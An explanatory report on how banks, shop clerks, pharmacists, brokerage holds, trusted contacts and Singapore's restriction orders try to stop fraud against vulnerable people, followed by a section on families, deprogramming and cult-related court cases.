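UK Finance's figures are consistent with some movement of this kind. Fraudulent international payments roughly doubled in 2025, from 5,983 to 12,312, and their value rose by 40 per cent to £69.6 million. That was the first full year in which banks had to refund most victims of fraudulent transfers within the UK, which gave them more reason to stop those payments. Scammers may have responded by asking victims to send money abroad, or frauds that already relied on foreign accounts may have become more common. National totals don't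 show which explanation is right, because they don't track individual customers.

The APP figures make it hard to see when a victim sends a stopped payment through another bank, because they count each account as a case, not each person. If a bank stops a woman's £5,000 payment and she sends the same sum from an account at another bank the next day, the first bank can record £5,000 saved and the second £5,000 lost, and the totals don't show that it was the same money.

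In the BankSafe pilot, employees who suspected that somebody was trying to take a customer's money added a note to the customer's file to alert colleagues at other branches. The note doesn't help if the customer goes to a different bank.

In Britain, police can use the Vulnerable Victims Notification to tell banks and other payment firms that a customer is especially exposed to fraud. By 2025, 32 of the 45 police forces used it and 27 banking brands took part. The firms received 741 notifications that year. Even if all of them followed Banking Protocol calls, only about one call in 16 led to a notification.

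## What can shop staff, money-transfer agents and pharmacists do?

A customer may still be able to pay through a shop after a bank turns them away. The woman in Ohio whose bank manager talked her out of withdrawing $15,000 was going to feed the cash into a machine at a local store. If the bank had handed over the money, the last person near her would have been a shop assistant who knew nothing about her account and probably had other customers waiting.

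### Why scammers send people to shops

Gift cards suit scammers because the buyer only has to read out the numbers on the back. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do* (2021), the cards are also easy to find, give buyers fewer protections than some other ways of paying, and let the scammer stay anonymous. Money sent through a company such as Western Union can be collected as cash in another town or country within minutes. A cryptocurrency kiosk takes banknotes and sends digital currency to the address the customer enters, which in a fraud is the scammer's.

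A cashier sells the gift card, and a remittance agent, often a shopkeeper who does this as a sideline, takes the cash for the transfer. Kiosks are unstaffed. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the machines stand in places such as grocery and liquor stores. The nearest worker is therefore usually there to sell something else.

Cashiers probably see a smaller share of fraud than they did five years ago. From 2018 to 2021, American fraud victims reported gift cards more often than any other payment method. In the first nine months of 2021, 26 per cent of those who said how they had paid named gift cards or reload cards. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that by 2025 credit cards were the most frequently reported method and bank payments accounted for the largest losses. The older ranking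 left out online shopping complaints, so the two rankings may not be comparable.

### What a cashier can and cannot see

A cashier can see how much the customer is spending, which cards she has chosen and whether she looks frightened. Staying on the phone throughout the purchase is a useful sign of a scam, because scammers tell buyers to stay on the line to keep them from calling anyone who might help. If a customer wants $500 of Google Play cards but can't say what Google Play is, the cashier is unlikely to get much stronger evidence.

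A cashier can't see a customer's bank account or earlier payments, and doesn't learn her name if she pays in cash. Scammers take advantage of this by sending people to several shops "so cashiers won't get suspicious", as AARP quotes the FTC. If the customer pays by card, her bank may see all of these purchases, but usually only the shop and the total, which could be for groceries.

The cashier also has very little time to intervene, because a gift card can be used as soon as he activates it, whereas a bank can hold a payment for a day. Even after activation, the money isn't always lost, and the FTC advises victims to keep the card and receipt and contact the card's issuer right away.

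Most fraud that cashiers can interrupt is probably quick. Of the $148 million that Americans reported losing through gift and reload cards in the first nine months of 2021, about half went to people posing as a government agency or a well-known business. Romance scammers also ask for gift cards, perhaps in amounts too small to attract attention. A clerk in a neighbourhood shop might notice that the same man buys a $100 card every week, but only if she is usually on shift when he comes in.

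### What Japanese shop staff have stopped

Japan has involved shop staff more systematically than most countries. Its convenience stores sell electronic money, which works much like a gift card, and police encourage clerks to speak to customers who buy a lot of it. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department's *令和８年上半期における特殊詐欺の認知・検挙状況等について* (2026) gives provisional figures for January to June 2026 on "special fraud", a police category that includes impersonation by phone, false bills, and investment and romance scams on social media.

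| Who stopped the fraud | Cases | Amount protected | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 353 | ¥1,139.9m | ¥3,229,000 |
| Convenience-store clerks | 343 | ¥33.4m | ¥97,000 |
| Friends, acquaintances, other cash-machine users and similar | 104 | ¥82.2m | ¥790,000 |
| Everyone else, including police, carers and a taxi driver | 98 | ¥31.2m | ¥319,000 |
| Total | 898 | ¥1,286.8m | ¥1,433,000 |

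Clerks stopped almost as many frauds as bank staff, but the average amount was about $600, compared with about $20,000 at a bank. Friends and bystanders stopped fewer than a third as many frauds as clerks but protected more than twice as much money.

The clerks' small total may understate their value. In nearby Aichi, convenience stores made about 70 per cent of the stops in frauds involving false bills, according to Aichi Prefectural Police's *令和７年中の特殊詐欺認知状況（４月末暫定値）* (2025). Victims of successful frauds of this kind in Tokyo lost an average of ¥6.3 million, so a clerk who interrupts the first instalment could save someone far more than ¥97,000. But many of the frauds that clerks stop may be small, and the figures don't distinguish these from the first instalments of larger ones.

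Clerks never handle most of the money. Online banking and cryptocurrency accounted for about 70 per cent of Tokyo's losses, and the category that includes electronic money for only 3.4 per cent. The number of frauds stopped fell by 14 per cent from the same period of 2025, even though recorded frauds rose by 16 per cent.

Japanese police also publish a prevention rate, which is the number of frauds stopped divided by the total number stopped or successful. The National Police Agency put the rate for "special fraud" at about 55 per cent in 2023, with more than 22,000 frauds stopped nationwide. That category did not yet include social-media investment and romance scams. For those scams alone, Shimane Prefecture's *令和６年中のＳＮＳ型投資・ロマンス詐欺発生状況について* reports a rate of 22.8 per cent in 2024, which matches 18 frauds stopped and 61 that succeeded. The 18 stops protected about ¥11.8 million, or 2 per cent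 of the money at stake, while the other 61 victims lost about ¥580 million. Long-term manipulation therefore looks much harder to stop by speaking to the customer than ordinary phone fraud, though Shimane is a small prefecture with few cases.

A prevention rate, like any total of stopped payments, can include customers who then paid elsewhere. It also rises when clerks report more of the frauds they stop, even if they stop no more than before. Aichi began a reporting scheme with its convenience stores in April 2025 and received more than 40 reports of stopped frauds in roughly the first month. Without the scheme, some of those clerks might still have intervened but not told the police.

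By May 2026 all 47 of Japan's prefectural police forces were assigning officers to give convenience stores regular advice, which at least gives clerks someone to ask, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *「国民を詐欺から守るための総合対策 2.0」の取組状況* (2026). Clerks can be targets too. Fraudsters have phoned shops, pretended to work for electronic-money companies and tricked staff into letting them use a card.

### Signs, limits and training in the United States

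American measures rely more on notices and limits. The FTC offers shops a sign for the gift-card rack, a sticker, a bookmark and an information card for cashiers. New York requires shops to post a warning where they sell the cards. Maryland's Gift Card Scams Prevention Act of 2024 requires shops to train employees who sell gift cards. Much of that law concerns tampering, in which thieves copy a card's numbers in the shop and empty it after a customer loads it. A cashier trained to inspect packaging won't necessarily notice that a buyer is frightened.

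In November 2018 the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania announced that Walmart, Target and Best Buy would lower their gift-card limits, restrict the use of store gift cards to buy other gift cards, and improve staff training. Reported national gift-card losses then rose from $70.6 million in 2018 to $100 million in 2019 and $115.1 million in 2020. In the first nine months of 2021, half of those who reported losing money on Target cards lost at least $2,500, and 30 per cent lost $5,000 or more. The limits didn't end large losses, but these losses might have been higher without them, since many kinds of fraud grew during the pandemic.

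Only about 14 per cent of the gift-card reports in 2021 involved $5,000 or more, but they accounted for $111 million of the $148 million lost. A purchase limit could reduce these large losses if cashiers were still likely enough to step in when purchases are smaller. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scammer wants $5,000 and a cashier has a 10 per cent chance of ending the fraud. Without a limit, the victim buys everything at one till and loses $4,500 on average. With a limit of $500, she has to pass ten cashiers. If each still has a 10 per cent chance, the probability that one of them stops her rises to 65 per cent, and her average loss falls to about $2,900. But a $500 purchase looks more ordinary. If that reduces each cashier's chance to 2 per cent, she loses almost $4,500 on average, about the same as without a limit.

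A limit therefore works better when cashiers also question moderate purchases. A large chain could test this by randomly choosing which branches show a question on the till screen. Shops and card issuers can trace where each card was activated, so they could compare later fraud reports between the two groups of branches. The comparison could include reports about cards bought at another branch the same day.

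Transaction limits matter more at cryptocurrency kiosks, where the customer may not speak to anyone. The commission's *Bitcoin ATMs* (2024) reported that fraud losses through these machines grew nearly tenfold between 2020 and 2023, to more than $110 million, and that the median loss in the first half of 2024 was $10,000. Since January 2024, California has barred kiosk operators from taking more than $1,000 a day from a customer. A $10,000 payment then takes ten days, which gives a relative or a bank time to notice, unless the scammer sends the victim to several operators' machines.

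### When the agent is part of the fraud

All these measures depend on the person behind the counter being honest, and the commission's cases against two money-transfer companies show that this isn't always so. In 2009 MoneyGram paid $18 million to settle charges that it had let fraudsters use its system and that some of its Canadian agents had taken part in the fraud. According to the commission's complaint, about 131 of MoneyGram's more than 1,200 agents in Canada accounted for over 95 per cent of the fraud complaints it received in 2008 about transfers to Canada.

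In 2017 Western Union admitted aiding and abetting wire fraud and agreed to pay $586 million. Some of its agents had processed victims' payments in return for a share of the money. In 2018 MoneyGram agreed to pay $125 million over allegations that it had broken earlier settlements. The Federal Trade Commission said that for 18 months in 2015 and 2016 the company had failed to block people it knew, or should have known, were using its service for fraud.

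Training won't stop corrupt agents, who already know what fraud looks like. They often work at the receiving end of the transfer, where they pay out the cash and can ignore a false name, so an honest clerk who takes the victim's money never meets them. The company can see both ends, and when complaints are as concentrated as they were in Canada, it can find suspicious locations by counting the complaints about each one. A high count doesn't prove complicity, since a careless agent near a gang's base would also attract complaints, but it is a good reason to stop payouts there during an investigation.

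### Pharmacists

Pharmacies in the United States also sell gift cards, and the FTC names CVS and Walgreens among the stores that scammers favour. A cashier at the front normally sells the card, while the pharmacist works at a separate counter. The cashier sees as little of the customer's situation as a cashier in any other shop.

Pharmacists are more promising because they see the same people repeatedly. Berenbrok and colleagues (2020) found that older and disabled Americans on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, visited a community pharmacy a median of 13 times a year and a primary care doctor 7 times. A pharmacist may notice that a widow has become confused, or that she has stopped collecting a medicine because she can't afford it. But both have many innocent explanations, and the pharmacist can't see her payments.

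Pharmacies already do related work for victims of domestic abuse. In March 2020, during Spain's first lockdown, the Canary Islands launched Mascarilla-19, a scheme in which a woman could ask for a "mask 19" at a pharmacy and staff would alert the emergency services. Other Spanish regions soon adopted it. The British government started a similar scheme, Ask for ANI ("Action Needed Immediately"), in January 2021, initially in up to 2,300 Boots stores and 255 independent pharmacies. When someone asks for ANI, staff take them to a private room and help them contact the police or a support service.

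A codeword helps people who know they are in danger but can't say so openly. Most scam victims don't realize they are in danger. Jackie Crenshaw, for example, told a detective that nobody was defrauding her, so she was unlikely to ask a pharmacist for help. A codeword might suit someone whose grandson is taking her pension, or a man who has begun to doubt the "police officer" on his phone but is afraid to hang up. The number of abuse victims who have used these schemes can't show whether a codeword would help people who still trust the manipulator.

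The private room may be more useful for them than the codeword. A pharmacist who has known a customer for years could ask her there whether anyone new is helping with her money. This suggestion is based on an analogy with domestic abuse and would need its own trial.

Shops could also borrow the idea of a signal that the manipulator can't detect. If a scammer is listening on the phone, a cashier can hold up a printed card that reads "Is someone telling you to buy these?" and the customer can nod.

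### Is this a fair thing to ask of a cashier?

Many cashiers don't stay long. If half of a shop's cashiers leave each year and it trains everyone only in January, about a quarter of those at the tills on an average day will have missed the session. A question on the till screen also reaches new cashiers. Cashiers' low pay is a good argument against making them liable for a customer's losses, but a weaker one against having them ask a single question.

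American shops can generally refuse a sale if the reason isn't discriminatory, but a chain may require cashiers to get a manager's approval first. Staff who fear offending a customer will find it easier to ask about a purchase if the shop tells them to ask everyone who spends above a certain amount. The question then sounds routine, and the cashier hasn't accused anyone if a suspicion turns out to be wrong.

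Asking everyone is also better than questioning only old people. In Tokyo, 47 per cent of special-fraud victims in the first half of 2026 were under 60. Staff who judged by age would overlook them and annoy many older customers who were buying presents.

A rule that delays transfers based on their amount is harder to apply fairly at a remittance counter, where many of the people delayed would be migrants supporting their families. An agent could instead ask whether the sender has ever met the recipient in person, which someone sending money to her mother can answer immediately. A victim who has been coached can lie, but one who hasn't may have to admit that she has never met the recipient.

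## When may an institution call a relative or hold the money?

A cashier has a minute or two to question a customer, but an American brokerage firm can hold a suspicious withdrawal for weeks and phone someone the customer chose in advance. Both powers are useful against slow manipulation because they give a friend or relative time to talk to the person before the money leaves the account. However, a hold also lets a company keep competent adults from using their own savings.

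### Naming a trusted contact

A trusted contact is someone the customer names in advance, whom the firm may call if it suspects harm. The main rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s supervision. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11* announced that from February 2018 firms would have to make "reasonable efforts" to get a contact's name and details. Rule 4512 sets out this duty, which covers customers of every age, but they can decline to name anyone.

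The firm can call the contact about possible exploitation or failing health, or because it can't reach the customer. The contact gains no control over the account and can't cancel a payment.

Most investors still haven't named a trusted contact. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 42 per cent said they had authorised one, up from 38 per cent in 2021. Among those without one, 81 per cent couldn't recall being asked, and 49 per cent said they would be willing to name one. If they all did, the share would rise to about 68 per cent. Some investors may have forgotten being asked, but reluctance doesn't look like the main obstacle.

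FINRA wants to let firms say "emergency contact" instead, and to make it easier for one contact to cover all of a customer's accounts. Some people name a contact for one account and overlook the others. SIFMA, the industry's trade body, supports the new wording in its *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026), arguing that clients will understand it more easily. A firm could test this by offering each wording to half of its new customers.

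### A hold, day by day

FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* sets out when a firm may place a hold, but doesn't require one. The customer must be 65 or over, or an adult whom the firm reasonably believes cannot protect their own interests because of a mental or physical impairment. The firm must also reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting the customer, has done so or will try to. Financial exploitation includes gaining control of money through "deception, intimidation or undue influence", so the rule covers a person who fakes a romance as well as a relative who steals.

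Suppose Helen, a 71-year-old customer, asks her broker on a Monday to sell $180,000 of shares and wire the money abroad. Her fiancé, whom she has never met in person, needs it to get equipment through customs. Her trusted contact is her brother.

| Business days after the hold starts | Without public holidays | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | The firm starts an internal review immediately |
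| 2 | Wednesday | Deadline for telling Helen and her brother about the hold and the reason for it |
| 15 | Three weeks | The hold ends unless the review supports the firm's suspicion |
| 25 | Five weeks | The hold ends unless the firm has also alerted a state regulator, another state agency or a court |
| 55 | Eleven weeks | The hold ends unless an agency or court extends it |

The broker needs a supervisor, lawyer or compliance officer to authorise the hold. The firm would leave Helen's brother out if it reasonably believed he was involved in the exploitation, or if it couldn't reach him.

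The brother's answer may settle the matter. If he has had dinner with the fiancé and seen the customs papers, the firm has good reason to release the money. If he has never heard of the man, he can't stop the payment himself, but he can visit Helen that evening, and she may cancel it after they talk.

If Helen still insists, the firm will probably report the case to Adult Protective Services, the state or local agency that investigates abuse of vulnerable adults. The agency or a court can end or extend the hold at any point. If neither acts by day 55, the hold expires and she can send the money.

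Her other payments should continue in the meantime. Under existing FINRA guidance, a firm that restricts a whole account must still let through legitimate payments such as regular bills.

The rule originally covered only withdrawals, which firms could hold for up to 25 business days. In a 2020 review, FINRA concluded from feedback that its tools were helpful but needed strengthening. In March 2022, it extended the rule to sales of securities and allowed holds to last another 30 business days. In a survey for the review, 53 per cent of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Of those firms, about 59 per cent said such matters took 51 to 100 business days on average. The survey counted firms rather than holds, so it can't show how often holds expire too soon.

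### What protects the staff

Staff who report a suspicion have stronger federal protection than staff who block a payment. The Senior Safe Act of 2018 gives banks and other financial institutions, and their trained employees, immunity for reporting suspected exploitation of an older customer to the authorities, provided they act in good faith and with reasonable care. It doesn't authorise anyone to hold money or call a relative.

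Rule 2165 gives firms a "safe harbor" from three other FINRA rules, including one against misusing customers' funds. FINRA can't discipline a firm under those rules for a proper hold, but the customer can still sue.

State law can offer more. In January 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members include the state securities regulators, approved a model act for states to copy. The act lets brokers and investment advisers delay a suspicious payment and speak to someone the customer has designated, and gives them immunity from liability if they act in good faith and with reasonable care. Before the act, privacy laws made it difficult for advisers to discuss a suspicious payment with a client's family. By the end of 2020, thirty states had similar provisions.

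FINRA's rules don't apply to ordinary bank accounts, and only five of those thirty states (Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington) extended the provisions to all financial institutions. Banks in other states have to rely on separate state laws or their account terms. Helen's broker could therefore hold her $180,000 while her bank sent her savings to the scammer. In Britain, bank staff can call the police to a branch, and since October 2024 banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

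### The changes proposed in 2026

On 13 August 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to approve longer holds for older or impaired customers and a new hold for customers of any age. The longest hold for older or impaired customers would rise from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks (FINRA, 2026). In the version FINRA published in January, a firm could add each extra 30 days only if it still suspected exploitation and had followed up with the authorities without getting a response. Adult protection officials say that investigations can take more than a year, so even 145 business days would sometimes be too few.

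The new Rule 2166 would let a firm delay a payment by any customer for up to 10 business days if it reasonably believed fraud was involved. The January version allowed five. FINRA calls the delay a "speed bump" and hopes staff will use the time to talk to the customer away from the scammer's influence. Some firms already claim a similar power in their account agreements.

A delay of ten business days may be enough for a customer who has been panicked into paying, but it is short for a romance scam that has gone on for months. Derek, the Santander customer, took about six weeks to change his mind after staff warned him. If he had been a customer of an American brokerage, the proposed delay would have ended about a month before he changed his mind.

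The SEC generally has up to 240 days after a proposal's official publication to decide, according to FINRA (2026), so a decision could come as late as spring 2027. Sagalow (2026), in *House backs an emergency brake on elder fraud*, reports bipartisan support for a House bill to protect investors who are 65 or over or have an impairment. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, told FINRA that it "must go further".

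### Did the state laws reduce abuse?

States adopted the model act's provisions at different times. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi used those differences in timing to test whether the new powers worked. The study appeared in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2023, but the estimates below come from the August 2022 draft.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in abuse reports instead of their levels. If reports rose by ten in a state without the law and by seven in a state that had just adopted it, the estimate would be that the law prevented three. This works only if reports in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. Carlin and colleagues found that reports in adopting and non-adopting states had followed the same trend before adoption, and that when a state adopted the law was unrelated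 to its earlier abuse reports, its older population or their income. About three-quarters of the weight in the main estimate came from comparing adopting states with states that did not adopt the law during the study.

Carlin and colleagues' first outcome was the monthly number of reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial institutions sent to the US Treasury, counted in 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020. The average county had 1.3 reports a month. Adoption reduced this by 0.186, or 14 per cent. The effect grew from 9 per cent of the average after one year to 23 per cent after two, perhaps because firms needed time to train staff and collect contacts' names.

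The second outcome was financial crime recorded by police in an FBI database. Here Carlin and colleagues compared victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by about 4 per cent of their average after one year and 7 per cent after two. The fall was larger for crimes involving more than about $700, which are more likely to involve a broker or adviser.

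The number of reports to the Treasury would by itself be a weak measure of how much money older people lose to abuse. An institution has to report a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more even if it stops the payment, so a prevented fraud can count the same as a successful one. A call to a trusted contact can also clear up a suspicion that would otherwise have led to a report. A new law probably makes staff more alert too, which would increase reports and hide some of the law's benefit.

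The police figures help because banks' reporting habits don't affect them and the analysis included only crimes with an actual loss. Many victims never go to the police, but that could explain the drop only if victims over 65, and not those slightly younger, became more reluctant to report just as each state adopted the law. The drop therefore makes a real fall in abuse likely, and 4 to 7 per cent is probably a safer estimate of its size than the 14 per cent.

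It is less clear whether the laws stopped scams by strangers. The drop in reports came mainly from banks and securities firms, whose cases mostly involved relatives and carers. There was no similar drop in reports from money-transfer businesses, which mostly involved overseas scams, but the laws hadn't given those businesses new powers. The study is good evidence that a phone call can deter a grandson from stealing, but it doesn't show how often a call would save someone like Helen.

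The estimates changed a great deal between drafts. *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020) reported 4 to 6 per cent fewer suspected cases and 4.5 per cent fewer personal bankruptcies among older people. The bankruptcy result is missing from the 2022 abstract, which uses the crime figures instead. The later draft covered more months, and an effect that builds over time will look larger in a longer study, but this may not explain why the fall in reports more than doubled. Readers can be more confident that reports fell than in the estimated size of the fall.

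The drafts also differ on isolation. In 2022 Carlin and colleagues found larger effects where older people were more isolated, judging by Facebook friendships within each county and the number of religious congregations per person. In 2020 they had credited deeper social connections for the laws' effects, partly because the laws worked better in places with larger congregations. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because if two counties have the same number of worshippers, the one with larger congregations has fewer congregations. The same county could therefore count as well connected in the 2020 draft and isolated in the 2022 draft.

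The Facebook measure avoids that problem, but it describes counties rather than people, and an isolated person can live in a sociable county. The later result fits the idea that an adviser's call matters most when nobody else is likely to notice, but it doesn't show that isolated customers were the ones who benefited.

### Singapore's restriction orders

In the United States, a hold stops a payment from only one firm, and a determined customer may have money elsewhere. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police restrict a person's accounts at several banks at once. It applies to adults of any age and was written for people who refuse to believe they are being defrauded.

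Before issuing an order, an officer must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one, and that the order is necessary to protect the person. The government describes orders as a last resort, for use after persuasion has failed. The Act covers scams carried out mainly by phone or online, so it wouldn't apply to a nephew who pressures his aunt in person.

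A restriction order blocks transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. By default, the police send it to Singapore's seven largest retail banks. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of about six months. The account holder can ask the police to release money for living expenses and bills.

An appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force while he considers the appeal. The police therefore both impose the restriction and hear complaints about it. A court would be a more independent check, but it would have to act quickly to help someone who was about to buy a flat.

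The number of orders will be a poor guide to how well the Act works. A low number could mean that few people need an order, that police hesitate to use the power, or that people comply once an officer mentions an order. It would be more useful to know what people did with their money in the six months after their orders ended.

### Whose decision is it?

The classic defence of stopping someone for his own good comes from John Stuart Mill, who otherwise opposed it. In *On Liberty* (1859) he imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an onlooker may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Similarly, Helen wants to help a fiancé who doesn't exist and doesn't want to give $180,000 to a criminal, so a hold may serve her wishes better than the payment would.

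Mill thought that if the bridge was dangerous but not certain to collapse, the man should be warned and then left to decide. Joel Feinberg developed a similar view in *Harm to Self* (1986), arguing that others may stop a person temporarily to find out whether a risky choice is truly voluntary. This reasoning supports holding the money while someone tells Helen what the firm suspects, but it gives less support to a hold in its sixth month, when she has heard the evidence repeatedly and still wants to pay.

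Defenders can reply that Helen hasn't had a fair chance to weigh the evidence if the scammer is still messaging her every day. Derek's change of mind after six weeks supports them. But the same argument could justify a hold of almost any length, because the firm can treat her continued refusal as proof that she is still under the scammer's influence. A fixed limit prevents that, even though it means the firm will sometimes release money to a scammer.

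Mill's example fits Jean Booth less well, because she partly knew that her correspondent would never come. Some people may prefer to pay for a relationship they suspect is false. If a customer understands the evidence and still chooses to pay, holding the money any longer overrules her choice rather than protecting it.

Institutions can reduce the conflict by asking people beforehand. Customers who name a trusted contact already give a firm permission to share its concerns with that person. Singapore's large banks also let customers lock part of their savings, which blocks online transfers of that money until the customer passes stricter checks to unlock it. A person who does this while thinking clearly has less reason to complain later that the bank interfered.

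#### Age

Rule 2165 covers customers aged 65 and over whether or not they are impaired. A healthy investor of 66 can therefore face an eleven-week hold on a payment that the rule wouldn't cover if they were 64. FINRA defends the age threshold by arguing that older investors have less time to earn back a loss and that Adult Protective Services exists to investigate their cases. The firm still needs a reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer before it can place a hold.

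That defence explains why older people might need more help, but not why younger victims should get none. The proposed 10-day delay would narrow the gap, but it would also impose a delay on many more people who hadn't asked for one.

#### Payments that were genuine

Helen's fiancé might be real, and wrongly holding her payment could make her lose a house purchase. A longer hold would probably do more harm. FINRA acknowledges that customers may lose investment opportunities, resent the intrusion and move their money elsewhere, but says it cannot estimate these costs. Rule 2165 has no appeal process of its own, so Helen would have to persuade the firm or get an agency or court to intervene.

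A broker who earns fees on a client's savings has a reason to keep them, and could in theory delay a transfer to a competitor by calling it suspicious. Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory actions against advisers after states adopted the laws allowing holds, which is reassuring, although regulators may not hear about every unjustified delay. Firms could publish how many holds they place, how many turn out to be mistaken and how long the mistaken ones last.

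#### When the contact is the abuser

The person Helen trusts may be the one taking her money. In a random sample of 1,051 elder exploitation cases reported to the Treasury, 36 per cent involved a family member. Victims lost an average of about $50,000 when they knew the culprit and $17,000 when the culprit was a stranger. A romance scammer might persuade Helen to name him as her contact, so a firm should be wary if she replaces her brother with somebody new shortly before a large withdrawal.

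The rules let a firm leave out a contact it reasonably believes is involved in the manipulation, but this helps only if the firm has noticed the involvement. An honest contact can also fail to help, like the parents who spoke to their son's scammer and then lent him £500,000.

Naming two contacts makes it more likely that at least one can help. If each has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, deceived or impossible to reach, and the risks are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. The risks are not independent for a son and daughter-in-law who live together, so a daughter and an old colleague would be a better pair. The drawback is that the firm has to notify every contact it can reach and doesn't suspect. With two contacts, the chance that at least one is unsuitable rises to 19 per cent, and a dishonest one would learn about the hold. That person still couldn't access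 the money, and the honest contact would know that something was wrong.

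## How do families help someone leave a cult?

A hold protects money, so it does little to help parents whose daughter has left university to live in a religious commune. Most research on how families try to get someone out of such a group comes from the 1970s and 1980s, when the Unification Church, Hare Krishna and similar movements were recruiting young people across North America and Western Europe. Sociologists usually call these groups new religious movements because "cult" implies disapproval.

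### How people leave on their own

The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the claim that the Unification Church's recruiting methods were irresistible by studying more than 1,000 people who attended its residential weekends. The church controlled almost everything about the setting, and guests rarely had a chance to talk to each other without a member present. Even so, Barker reports in *In God's Name* that 90 per cent of the guests didn't join, and most of those who did later left without any outside intervention. According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), about 10 per cent of guests joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, so roughly six in ten joiners had gone by then.

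The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed about 100 guests through a 21-day programme run by the same church in the United States. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) reports that 71 per cent dropped out after the first two days and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who stayed beyond the first weekend liked the group more and accepted more of its teaching than those who left. Among those who stayed, the people who eventually joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. This matches what Stark and Lofland saw among Moon's early American followers, though Galanter's result rests on only about nine joiners.

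These figures should reassure parents whose son joined last month more than parents whose son joined seven years ago. The son who joined seven years ago has already stayed longer than most of the people who joined with him, and whatever made them leave hasn't made him leave.

Stuart Wright, another sociologist, studied what prompts people to leave by comparing 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, Hare Krishna or the Children of God with 45 who were still members. People often left after something had broken their isolation from the outside world, or after they fell in love with another member and the relationship competed with their loyalty to the group. Others became disillusioned with leaders who ignored their own teaching, or with a group that never achieved what it had promised. Some groups seem to see couples as a risk. Barker describes a woman she calls Amy, who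 joined a movement where full members had to be celibate and leaders might separate two people who grew too close by sending them to different parts of the world.

In 1986 Wright and Elizabeth Piper concluded that parents' disapproval was the most important factor in explaining why young people left. That should comfort families who fear that any criticism will drive a child further away. The finding could partly reflect hindsight, though, because someone who has left a group has a reason to remember that her parents were right.

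The psychologist Arthur Dole raised more basic doubts about Wright's study in his *Book Review* (1991). Wright found former members by advertising on college campuses and asking those who responded to suggest others, while the three groups gave him access to current members. Wright didn't show that either sample was typical, or report how long the former members had been out. His study is a good source of reasons for leaving, but a poor guide to how common each one is. *Disaffiliation from a New Religious Movement* (Coates, 2013), which draws on 23 former members of 11 groups, also disputes the popular view that members are trapped.

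### Forced removal and the courts

Many parents in the 1970s were unwilling to wait for their children to leave. Ted Patrick, a community worker in California, began offering what became known as deprogramming. Relatives or hired helpers seized the member, took him to a motel or private house, and kept him there while former members argued with him, sometimes for days, until he renounced the group.

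Some parents first sought a judge's permission by applying for conservatorship, an order that courts normally use for adults who can't look after themselves. In 1977 a San Francisco judge granted temporary orders over five adult members of the Unification Church so that their parents could have them deprogrammed. A California appeal court overturned the orders the same year in *Katz v. Superior Court* because nobody had shown that the five were unable to feed, clothe or house themselves. The appeal judges also said that a court couldn't decide whether a conversion came from faith or from coercive persuasion without questioning the validity of the faith itself.

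Other judges were more sympathetic to parents. Susan Peterson, a student who belonged to The Way, resisted her deprogrammers for about three days and then cooperated for nearly two weeks before returning to her fiancé, who was also a member. She sued. In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that parents who reasonably believed a cult had impaired their child's judgement were not liable for false imprisonment if the child at some point went along with the deprogramming.

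This reasoning is weak because a captive has every reason to look cooperative. In 1991 Jason Scott, an 18-year-old Pentecostal in Washington State, pretended that his deprogrammers had persuaded him. After five days they took him out to dinner to celebrate, and he escaped. In 1995 a jury awarded him almost $5 million. The Cult Awareness Network was liable for about $1 million of this because a volunteer connected with it had referred Scott's mother to the deprogrammers. The network went bankrupt in 1996, and a federal appeal court upheld the verdict two years later. Scott's lawyer also worked for the Church of Scientology, one of the network's main targets.

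By then forced deprogramming was already rare in the United States. Its practitioners had been moving to voluntary methods since the 1980s, partly because they feared lawsuits and partly because they had learned more about what persuaded people. The practice lasted longer in Japan. Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, said his family had confined him for more than twelve years, until 2008. He won damages from his relatives and others who had helped them, and Japan's Supreme Court let the award stand in 2015.

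### Were the converts brainwashed?

Forced removal is easier to defend if the member never really chose to join. Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in California, had worked with American prisoners of war returning from Korea and saw methods in cults similar to those used on the prisoners. In the *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986), written for the American Psychological Association, she and five colleagues set out the clinicians' case that a group can take over a person's judgement without violence. In their account, the group hides what it is until a recruit has made friends there, controls what she hears, keeps her busy and tired, and teaches her to fear leaving. On this view, an outsider who gets her away gives her back a choice the group took.

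Deception is the best-supported part of this argument, because a court can decide whether a recruiter lied without deciding whether brainwashing exists. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed two former members to sue the Unification Church for fraud. The two said recruiters had denied any connection with the church until after they had become deeply involved.

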